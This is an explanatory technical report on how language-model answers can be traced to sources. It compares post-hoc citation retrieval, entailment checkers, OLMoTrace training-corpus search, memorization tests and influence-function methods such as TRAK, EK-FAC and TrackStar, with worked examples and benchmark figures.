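Adding citations afterwards improved coverage on all four datasets but correctness on only one. This supports the conclusion that a second pass finds more of the right sources but often adds wrong ones, which is narrower than the conclusion the researchers draw. The versions that added citations afterwards also retrieved text before prompting the model, so they test when to add citations more than they test closed-book answers.

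*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model answers first and software then searches for matching evidence. Its document F1, which combines precision and recall for the documents cited, was 93.7 on general questions and 82.5 on questions written by experts, higher than that of any method that cited while writing. On biomedical questions it was 47.4, below the 58.1 of a model simply prompted to cite.

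But the search covered only a few documents already gathered for each question, an average of 1.6 for the general questions, 3.3 for the expert ones and 5 for the biomedical ones. That is very different from searching the web. Even with so few documents, the method had trouble finding the right sentences, with an F1 for evidence passages of 32.7 on the expert questions and 16.8 on the biomedical ones.

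None of these studies establishes how well a good web search could afterwards find support for a current frontier model's closed-book answers. They do suggest that the quality of the search matters at least as much as its timing.

### How an entailment checker works

An entailment checker estimates the probability that a claim follows from a passage. Developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Bohnet and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters and counted a claim as supported if the probability was at least 0.5. Many newer systems use a general-purpose language model instead.

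To score a whole answer y against a set of passages A automatically, Gao, Dai and colleagues take the best passage for each sentence and average the results:

support(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ max over passages e in A of P(e entails s) ].

If the best passages for an answer's two sentences have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.10, the answer scores 0.53.

Such scores can rank systems well and still be unreliable for individual answers. Across the systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested, the checker's average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, but the correlation was much lower for single questions.

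This is a problem for post-hoc retrieval, which relies on individual verdicts. When the checker chose the best of 50 paragraphs for each closed-book answer, human-rated support rose only from 55.6% to 59.0%. Systems that used the checker this way received lower human ratings than its scores would normally predict. Testing more passages gives the checker more chances to find real support, but also to accept a bad passage.

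### How often checkers are right

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of claims, evidence and human verdicts, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task had a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, of 77.7 on data similar to its training data and 81.9 on other datasets. GPT-4, reasoning step by step but without extra training, scored 73.3 and 78.9.

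The researchers examined more than 300 errors by a version of GPT-3.5 that explained its reasoning. In over 66% of them, the model missed a detail, such as a number, or failed to draw an inference that people make easily. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators saw the whole web page while the model saw only an extract. Sometimes the support was spread so widely across a page that no short extract could contain it.

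By November 2026, the best averages on another benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, were only about 80. The benchmark contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company develops GauntletScore, report 79.51 for their system, which combines three models. The best single model on the public leaderboard scored 79.45, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

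The average combines very different scores across datasets. The leading systems score about 90 on some datasets but only about 60 on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. In 2024, the best checker in AttributionBench scored 61.8 on a sample of ExpertQA. The two results use different measures, but they show little sign of progress on ExpertQA.

The labels may cause part of the difficulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that ambiguous claims and annotation errors can change which checkers rank highest. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, while three recent language models agreed with the annotators on 80.4% to 95.0% of two larger samples. If AttributionBench's finding about extracts applies to ExpertQA, some of the verdicts counted as errors on ExpertQA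 are for claims that no one could judge correctly from the extract.

Two of the models in GauntletScore accepted about 89% of supported claims on LLM-AggreFact but rejected only about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a pipeline tests 100 claims, each against one passage, and the passages support 60 of them. A checker with those rates would accept about 53 of the 60 and wrongly accept about 13 of the other 40, so about a fifth of the citations it attached would be wrong.

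Requiring two checkers to agree helps with the easier claims. When both models were highly confident that a passage supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but both were that confident for only 20% of the claims. A system could attach those citations automatically and send the remaining claims to a stronger model or a person.

Checkers struggle more when someone has designed the errors to be subtle. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and web citations, many with deliberate mistakes. One claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, as a finite sum, and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. When the models judged whether the source supported the claim, their F1 scores for "supported" ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and none was clearly best.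 Models with similar scores made different mistakes, some accepting too many bad citations and others rejecting too many good ones. A developer therefore needs to know both of a checker's error rates as well as its overall score.

### Medical answers with and without search

SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford researchers, checks whether the sources that chatbots give for medical answers support those answers. It splits each response into statements and has GPT-4 test every statement against the response's sources. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. The researchers then tested five models on 1,200 questions (Stanford HAI, *Generating Medical Errors*, 2024).

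| | GPT-4 with web search | Four models without search |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | The problem of invalid addresses disappeared | A significant share were invalid |
| Statements with no support in the sources | Up to 30% | Higher |
| Responses with full support | Slightly over half | Lower, down to about 10% for Gemini Pro |

Search solved the problem of invalid links, but the linked pages still did not always support the answers. In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. The link worked and the page was on the right subject, so a reader would have had to notice the type of machine to catch the mismatch.

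Results also depended on where the questions came from. Only 30% of the answers from GPT-4 with search were fully supported when the questions were based on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. The models did better on questions drawn from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages and from a reference work for doctors. Laypeople may therefore get the worst sources, even though they are the least able to recognize them.

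These figures date from early 2024 and are a poor guide to current products. They also measure only whether a response's own sources support it, so a later search might find good evidence for some of the statements that failed.

### Weak, circular and missing evidence

A search that starts from an answer can return a page that matches the answer but is not good evidence for it. RARR once checked a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. It found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. The page was genuine and about the right series, but it did not concern the original broadcast.

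*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. An entailment checker tests only whether the source supports the claim. A trial in healthy young adults could fully support a sentence about a drug's dose and still be a bad guide for an elderly patient.

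Support can also be circular. If one encyclopaedia publishes a wrong date and 20 websites copy it, a search finds 21 pages that agree. If someone posts a chatbot's answer online, a later search can find that post and cite it as support when the chatbot gives the same answer again. In both cases, the checker would be right that the pages support the claim, but the copies would add no independent evidence.

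One remedy is to count evidence with a common origin only once, as GauntletScore does. The benchmark result doesn't show how well this works on the web, because Hobbs and Hinson switched off web search and the weighing of multiple sources for that test. Copied pages often don't cite the original, so they may be hard to group.

A claim may be true even when a search finds no evidence for it. The evidence for Curie's violets might be in a letter that nobody has put online, behind a paywall, or on a page that the query missed. Obvious facts are also hard to source, because few writers bother to state them. Gao, Dai and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", for which searches tend to return pages on related topics.

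Scores such as FActScore penalize an unsupported claim whether it is false or merely unsourced. For readers, the label "no source found" is more accurate than "false", and a note of where the system looked makes it more useful. Another search can also help. Rao and colleagues describe AGREE, a 2024 system that trains a model to identify its own unsupported statements and search again for evidence. It raised citation recall by 16 to 37 points over prompting alone.

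### Claims that no single page supports

Some true claims need several sources at once. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A search for the date can easily find the second document but may miss the first, which doesn't mention the coup or the date.

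Splitting the answer into claims doesn't help here, because the answer leaves out the reasoning step "Kinshasa is the capital." A checker that tests one passage at a time will also reject both documents, since neither supports the full claim alone. The formula above has this flaw because it takes the maximum over single passages.

Buchmann and Gurevych measured the problem by giving two search tools each question, its correct answer, and about 20 documents to choose from. The table shows the percentage of the necessary documents that each tool ranked at the top. The last column is for GPT-5.2, which read all the documents and cited them as it answered. That column covers only the questions GPT-5.2 answered correctly.

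| Evidence needed | BM25 | Search by meaning | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document that states the answer | 98.5 | 99.4 | 100 |
| One document that implies "yes" or "no" | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| A chain of two to four facts | 48.7 | 70.4 | 87.0 |
| Two linked facts, or the time between two events | 70.8 | 68.0 | 93.8 |

Keyword search does poorly on yes-or-no questions because it can't find the relevant documents by matching the word "yes". When an answer depends on a chain of facts, even search by meaning misses about 30% of the documents, although it starts with the right answer and has only 20 candidates to choose from. GPT-5.2 has the advantage of reading everything before choosing. A post-hoc system could do the same by retrieving a larger set of passages and asking a strong model which of them together support the claim, but this would take more computation per claim.

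### Evidence of support, not of origin

When post-hoc retrieval succeeds, the reader learns that a particular page supports the answer, but not where the model got it. Neither the search nor the check involves the model that wrote the answer. If a schoolchild and a chatbot both wrote "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the pipeline would attach the same biography to both. The search engine's ranking determines which page comes first, whether or not the model learned from it.

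Once the system has revised 1911 to 1903, the page listing Curie's prizes is the cause of the new date, because the editor used it. But the page doesn't explain why the model first wrote 1911, so a developer who wants to trace that mistake needs to keep the original answer.

An unusual error can suggest where an answer came from. If a model misdates Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1911 and a search finds an old web page with the same mistake, the model may have learned it there. It may also have learned it from another page or mixed up her two prizes. Someone has to search the training data to find out whether it included the page.

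## Searching the training corpus for matching text

When a developer publishes a model's training data, outsiders can search it themselves. They can look for a particular page, count the documents that repeat a mistake, or look up the wording of an answer. The best-known tool for looking up wording is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that develops the OLMo models. It searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) that OLMo 2 32B Instruct trained on, including the post-training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

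### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace first finds the longest word-for-word matches between the answer and the corpus. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' speed test, contains about 105,000 runs of consecutive tokens, and scanning the corpus for each one would take far too long. OLMoTrace instead uses infini-gram, a search engine built on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of "born in Warsaw" are therefore next to each other in the list.

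Suppose an answer reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and kept violets in her laboratory." Starting at "born", the software looks up the rest of the sentence. No document contains all of it, but the lookup still ends at the point in the list where that text would belong. One of the two entries next to that point must share the longest opening with the text. If that entry reads "born in Warsaw and kept a diary", the longest match is "born in Warsaw and kept". The software does this from every token in parallel, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end partway through a word.

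Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list left to search. The index has 12 parts and each step needs two disk reads, so each token of the answer requires about 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads. At 80,000 reads a second, the lookups for a 100-token answer take 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without GPUs.

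Most matches are uninteresting, so the second step keeps only the distinctive ones. For a match made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the software computes

p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

where p is each token's share of the whole corpus. A low product means that the match is long, contains rare words, or both. To take invented round figures, if each of the five words in "was one of the most" makes up 1% of the corpus, the product is 10⁻¹⁰. In "born on Freta Street", if the first two words are just as common but "Freta" makes up one word in 100 million and "Street" one in 10,000, the product is 10⁻¹⁶. The street wins although the phrase is shorter. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but this led to less relevant documents.

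The software then fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches, combines extracts from the same document, and ranks the documents with BM25.

### Ranking by shared words

BM25 scores a document D against a query Q by adding up a contribution from each query word q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L) ]

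IDF(q) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) ]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in the document D, |D| is the document's length and L is the average length. N is the number of documents and n(q) is the number that contain the word, so IDF is high for rare words. The constants k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. k limits how much repeating a word raises the score. In a document of average length, a second occurrence raises the word's contribution by 37.5%, and further repeats can't raise it above 2.2 times the contribution of a single occurrence. b controls how heavily the formula penalizes long documents.

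Suppose the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is scored against two nine-word documents. One gives her birthplace in other words: "Madame Curie came into the world in Poland's capital." The other reads: "Marie Curie was in Warsaw for a 1932 ceremony." If both documents are of average length, each query word that occurs once in a document adds exactly its IDF to that document's score. The counts in this table are invented and assume a collection of a million documents.

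| Query word | Documents with the word | IDF | "Madame Curie came into the world…" | "Marie Curie was in Warsaw for…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 100 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Warsaw | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Marie | 5,000 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| born | 100,000 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 900,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| in | 900,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **9.3** | **21.6** |

The document about the ceremony scores more than twice as high, though it doesn't include her birthplace. An entailment checker should reverse the order if it recognises Warsaw as Poland's capital. In OLMoTrace, the document that supports the answer probably wouldn't reach the ranking step, because it shares no long run of words with the answer.

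OLMoTrace ranks documents using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues had an expert rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). For an early version, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with the expert's, so the researchers used them to tune the system. By GPT-4o's ratings, the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five, with 55.1% of the top five rated 2 or 3. The researchers seem to have tuned and tested on the same conversations, which would inflate these figures somewhat. The ratings also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a page about Curie's 1932 visit could score 2 without supporting the answer.

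### Which models offer it

According to Ai2, OLMoTrace covered two OLMo 2 models and the smaller OLMoE when it launched in April 2025. It now also works with Olmo 3, which was released in November 2025 and has a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Willison (2025) explains in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that the tracing button appears below the model's answers in the Ai2 Playground, a public chat site. The updated Olmo 3.1 models joined the Playground in December 2025.

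Few other developers publish everything that such a search needs. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement names Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus as fully open models. Marin's latest large training run started from 152 open datasets, which held 25.25 trillion tokens before duplicates were removed (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Ai2 has released the core of OLMoTrace as open-source software, so someone could index that collection too. Liu and colleagues' index took up 40 terabytes of disk. If disk use grows in proportion to the number of tokens, an index of Marin's raw data would take up about 220 terabytes.

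### Which facts the corpus contains, and which the model recalls

A corpus search can also start from a question with a known answer. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) did this for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each of 14,180 questions from two standard sets, it used BM25 to fetch the 100 best-matching pages and kept those that contained the answer's exact words. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then read the text around each match and judged whether it answered the question.

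| | Natural Questions (Google searches) | SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,610 | 10,570 |
| At least one page contains the answer's words | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| At least one page answers the question | 66.2% | 70.9% |

For about a tenth of the questions with a matching page, every match was a coincidence. One question is whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, and the dataset's answer is Rihanna. The search found her name in a sentence about Icelandic musicians who have worked with foreign stars.

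The models rarely answered correctly when the search found no support. A version of nanochat with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 0.8% of those questions in Natural Questions and 1.5% in SQuAD. On supported questions, the figures were 19.6% and 11.4%. Some of the difference may arise because facts missing from 97 million pages tend to be obscure.

Gu and colleagues also grouped the supported questions by how many pages answered them. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more such pages as on questions with one to five. The researchers don't report a number of pages at which recall becomes reliable. Their search fetches only 100 pages per question, so the counts understate how often the most common facts appear. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no effect of frequency. The researchers suggest that such models lack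 the capacity to memorize the facts, but these models got only about 1% of answers right, so an effect would be hard to detect.

Even the best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 28.3% of the supported Natural Questions correctly from memory, as judged by another model. It answered 52.8% correctly when the prompt included a passage from its training data. So a model may fail to recall a fact that is in its training data, sometimes on many pages. Larger models recall more, but finding a page in their corpus still doesn't show that they learned anything from it.

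### Finding a source that uses different words

In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues tested how well software can find the document an answer came from when wording is a poor guide. They trained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on invented encyclopaedia articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked the models five short questions about each article. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew which documents the models had learned them from. The collection also included anti-documents, which resemble an article but lack the facts that answer the questions.

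They asked each question plainly and in four altered forms. The obfuscated form swaps many words for unrelated ones and includes a key for decoding them. The role-play form puts the question inside a scenario, and the noise form surrounds it with irrelevant text. The indirect form asks about the subject in a roundabout way that may require several steps of reasoning.

The eleven baselines were ordinary ways of comparing texts, though BM25 was not among them. Nine used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other two counted shared word sequences and almost never placed a correct document in the top ten, probably because a short answer has so little text in common with a whole article.

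Li and colleagues proposed two alternatives. SteerFuse needs no extra training. It has the target model read each document and averages the model's hidden states, its internal numerical representations of the text, into a vector v. It represents the answer by adding up the output vectors W that the model uses to score each token y₁ to yₘ as a possible next token. The document's score is the cosine similarity between the two,

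cos(W(y₁) + … + W(yₘ), v),

which is high when the two vectors point in a similar direction. SteerFuse combines this with an ordinary comparison of meaning. ScoringModel instead trains a small network to recognise which documents match an answer. For an answer r with true source D₊ and a set of wrong documents D₋, including anti-documents, training minimises

−log [ exp s(r, D₊) / ( exp s(r, D₊) + Σ exp s(r, D₋) ) ],

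where s is the network's score for an answer and a document. The loss falls as the true source pulls ahead of the others. The researchers trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

The table shows the percentage of answers, averaged over the nine models, for which a correct document (the original or a faithful rewrite) appeared in the top ten.

| Form of the question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
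|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscated | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Noise | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel's lead is larger than it looks, because Li and colleagues compared it with the best of the eleven baselines for each model and form of question. But no method performed well on indirect questions. About 96% of the gain from combining SteerFuse's two scores came from the ordinary comparison of meaning, so the hidden states contributed little. They mattered more to ScoringModel on obfuscated questions, where versions that used hidden states alone found the source over three times as often as versions that used text alone.

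ScoringModel would be hard to use on a real corpus. It learns from pairs of answers and known sources, and the researchers had such pairs only because they planted the articles. It also ranked a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

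### What a match proves

A word-for-word match in the training data shows that the developer trained the model on that text. Ai2 (2025) has advertised OLMoTrace as a feature that "traces model outputs back to their source", an overstatement of what the method can show. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer, or even as supporting evidence for it.

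If OLMoTrace highlights "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", it may show ten pages chosen at random from thousands that contain the sentence. The model could have learned the fact from any of the others, from a paraphrase that the search can't find, or from all of them together. In another example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo solved a math competition problem. One line of its arithmetic, calculating the 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorized that line, but a model that has learned the general method would write the same thing.

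Common phrases also match by chance. Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and its reasoning wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a man named Matt Hall. None of the documents Willison saw had anything to do with him, so they could not explain the errors.

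Every part of a sentence can match text in the training corpus even if no document contains the whole sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. One match ends "when she won the 1988" and the next begins "Eurovision Song Contest". The two matches may come from different pages. The claim is true, but a model could join two phrases from the corpus into a false sentence in the same way.

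The matches may also miss the part of the answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Little of the text matched the training data, and of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. This is at least partly because decisions are short, but the same problem affects factual answers, since a word like "Warsaw" is too common to trace on its own.

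Small changes in wording can hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names of variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method, though it did better on excerpts of seven tokens. Failing to find a match is therefore poor evidence that the model made something up.

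The most informative matches involve wording or mistakes that are rare in the corpus. If a model misdates Curie's first Nobel Prize and only one page in the corpus contains the same error, that page is a likely source. If 500 pages contain it, the search shows how the model could have learned the error, but not from which page. Even when only one page matches, testing whether it caused the error requires retraining the model without it or computing an influence score.

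### When the training data are secret

For most models, outsiders can't run these searches. This includes most open-weight models, whose training data, Willison notes, remain impossible to audit. A developer could run OLMoTrace on its own secret corpus, since the method needs only the answer and the full training data. But showing users the matching documents could expose copyrighted text or personal information, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge even for their open corpus.

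Outsiders can search public collections instead. At Stony Brook University, Tuhin Chakrabarty's group is using infini-gram to find earlier uses of the language in books flagged as AI-written, according to Ai2 (2026). A match shows that someone else had already used the phrase, and where, but not that the model behind the book trained on that page. Finding no match proves even less, because the developer may have trained on licensed or scanned text that no public collection includes.

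Someone who already suspects that a particular text is the source can test directly whether an open-weight model has memorized it. The usual test gives the model about 50 tokens from the text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. If it does, and the prose is distinctive, the model almost certainly trained on the text or on a copy of that passage. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, measured how much of 200 books various models had memorized. The results varied enormously, and in extreme cases a model could generate an entire book almost word for word. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, by some of the same researchers, found significantly more memorized text when it also counted continuations with small differences.

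A novelist could use this test to show that a model was trained on their book, but not that a particular story the model wrote drew on it. A model that fails to reproduce the book may still have been trained on it, since models memorize only some of their training data. The test is even less useful for tracing a fact like Curie's birthplace, because a model could recite a whole biography of her and still have learned the fact from other pages.

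## Estimating which training documents caused an answer

Retraining a model without a document is the most direct test of whether the document caused an answer, but it is rarely practical because it takes so much computation. Ai2 would need 3.2 billion extra training runs to test every document in OLMo 2's corpus this way. Even small versions of the experiment are demanding. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to check its attributions by retraining.

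One run per document would not be enough either, because runs differ by chance, and a model can lose an answer even when every document stays in the corpus. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, retrained a small model eight times with nothing removed. Of 50 questions that the original had answered correctly, the new copies got between 80% and 92% right.

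Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. These functions give each training document an influence score, which is an estimate of its effect on the answer that requires no retraining.

### The influence formula

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) gives the full derivation. Let L(θ, z) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a text z, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. For a query q, which consists of the question x and the answer y, the loss is −log P(y | x). Training on n documents z₁ to zₙ aims to find the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over those documents.

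Now give one document s a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, s).

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n removes the document. At a minimum, the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ, zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ, s) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, s) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, s).

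H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Removing the document changes ε by −1/n, so it moves the weights by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, s). Multiplying that movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

loss on q without s − loss on q with s ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, s).

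Because the loss is −log P(y | x), the left side is the difference in log probability that defines a causal source. Researchers usually drop the 1/n, which is the same for every document.

The document's gradient describes how the document pushes the weights during training. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is small for weights that the rest of the corpus constrains tightly. The query's gradient describes how that change affects the answer.

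For example, a model might have a single weight and 1,000 training documents. If the query's gradient is −0.3, one document's gradient is −0.4 and the curvature is 2, removing that document raises the query's loss by 0.001 × (−0.3) × (−0.4) / 2 = 0.00006. If the curvature is 0.02 instead, removing the document raises the loss by 100 times as much.

### Four ways to approximate it

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. This matrix is far too large to store or invert, and the main methods differ in what they use instead.

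*Gradient similarity* leaves out the curvature and scores each training document by the dot product of the two gradients, or the cosine of the angle between them. A related method, TracIn, adds up these dot products over several checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate at that checkpoint.

*TRAK* uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a few thousand numbers, which roughly preserves dot products. If φ(z) is the compressed gradient for text z, and Φ is a table with one row for each document, the score is

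φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(s) × (1 − p̄),

where p̄ is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of document s. The small matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian.

*TrackStar* also compresses the gradients. It then scales down the directions in which gradients are generally large and gives every gradient the same length, so that a few documents with huge gradients don't top every list. Finally, it compares gradients by their cosine. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Their version also corrects for the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, and adapts the scaling to the type of question.

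*EK-FAC* keeps the most detail about curvature. It treats each layer separately and combines two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 17.6 trillion entries, while the two small ones together have 17.8 million. A simpler version, K-FAC, skips a final correction that needs another pass over the data.

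All these methods are much slower than keyword search. Yu and colleagues ranked 5,000 short documents for 200 questions on a 4-billion-parameter model, using gradients for 130 million added weights. On one GPU, computing EK-FAC and two simpler scores together took about 39 hours, and TRAK took 2.7 hours. Keyword search with BM25 took about six seconds on a CPU. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents, so studies of pretraining usually score only a sample of the corpus.

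### Where the derivation breaks down

Large networks violate most of the assumptions behind the formula.

- *Training has reached a minimum.* Developers usually stop earlier, so the gradient is not zero and the first step of the derivation fails.
- *The loss curves upward in every direction.* In practice it is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and the Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers get around this by adding a constant to the curvature or using a related matrix that can't be negative. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that such fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of retraining.
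- *The effect is small and linear.* The formula extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in one document's weight. It can therefore miss what a group of documents does together.
- *Retraining has one outcome.* The formula estimates a single number, but retraining gives a different result each time.

Experiments are needed to tell whether the scores are still useful, and most test whether the scores identify the documents that state a fact.

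### Keyword search finds more of the documents that state a fact

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the first large test in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). Their benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, has about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank training examples and 31,479 test questions. For each question, it lists the training examples that state the relevant fact. BM25 found these examples better than every method based on gradients or embeddings, even after the researchers tuned those methods for their best performance. On a second benchmark of synthetic facts, the other methods came much closer to BM25, especially when the wording varied.

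*FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's results dropped sharply on FTRACE-TREX when the questions were paraphrased. It also reports that TracIn tends to return sentences with the same missing word, probably because they produce similar gradients. If the missing word is "Warsaw", TracIn may return a sentence about a battle there instead of one about Marie Curie's birthplace.

At the much larger scale of pretraining, TrackStar also did worse than BM25 at finding documents that state the fact. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

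That range may understate how well EK-FAC works, because Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data. They found that factual answers depend on more specific and less common documents than reasoning does, so the sample could by chance have missed the most influential documents for a fact.

BM25 is not the best method in every test. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the DATE-LM benchmark showed that no single method was best across its tasks and that the results depended heavily on how each test was designed.

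### The most influential document need not state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues explain TrackStar's worse result differently. They argue that the test measures whether a document supports the answer, while TrackStar estimates how much the document helped cause it, and a document can make an answer more likely without stating it. They also found that influence and factual support align more closely as models grow.

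This explanation is reasonable, but it makes a bad score hard to recognise. If a method returns an irrelevant document, its developer can always say that the document had a hidden effect. Ruling out such an effect requires either facts whose sources are known in advance or actual retraining, and Yu and colleagues used both.

### Invented facts, repeated documents and look-alikes

Yu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. In one task, each fact is that a made-up function always returns a particular made-up value, so the model could have learned it only from the documents that state it.

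The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. Another model wrote these documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test questions used the phrase "The output of…", which never appeared in the documents. In a harder version, the researchers added one look-alike for every real document. Each look-alike copied the wording of the question and ended in the correct value but was about a different function.

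A second task used rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the queue called Birch, and one without goes to Cedar. The question might then ask about a valise.

If a fact has N documents, recall is the share of them that appear in the top N. The table gives recall in percent for 50 facts. The last two columns are averages over different values of N.

| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents per fact | Functions with look-alikes | Sorting rules |
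|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| EK-FAC | 70 | 45 | 6 | 19 |
| TRAK, usual compression | 88 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| TRAK, less compression | 97 | 51 | 0 | 10 |
| TrackStar | 22 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient dot product | 1 | 11 | 0 | 4 |

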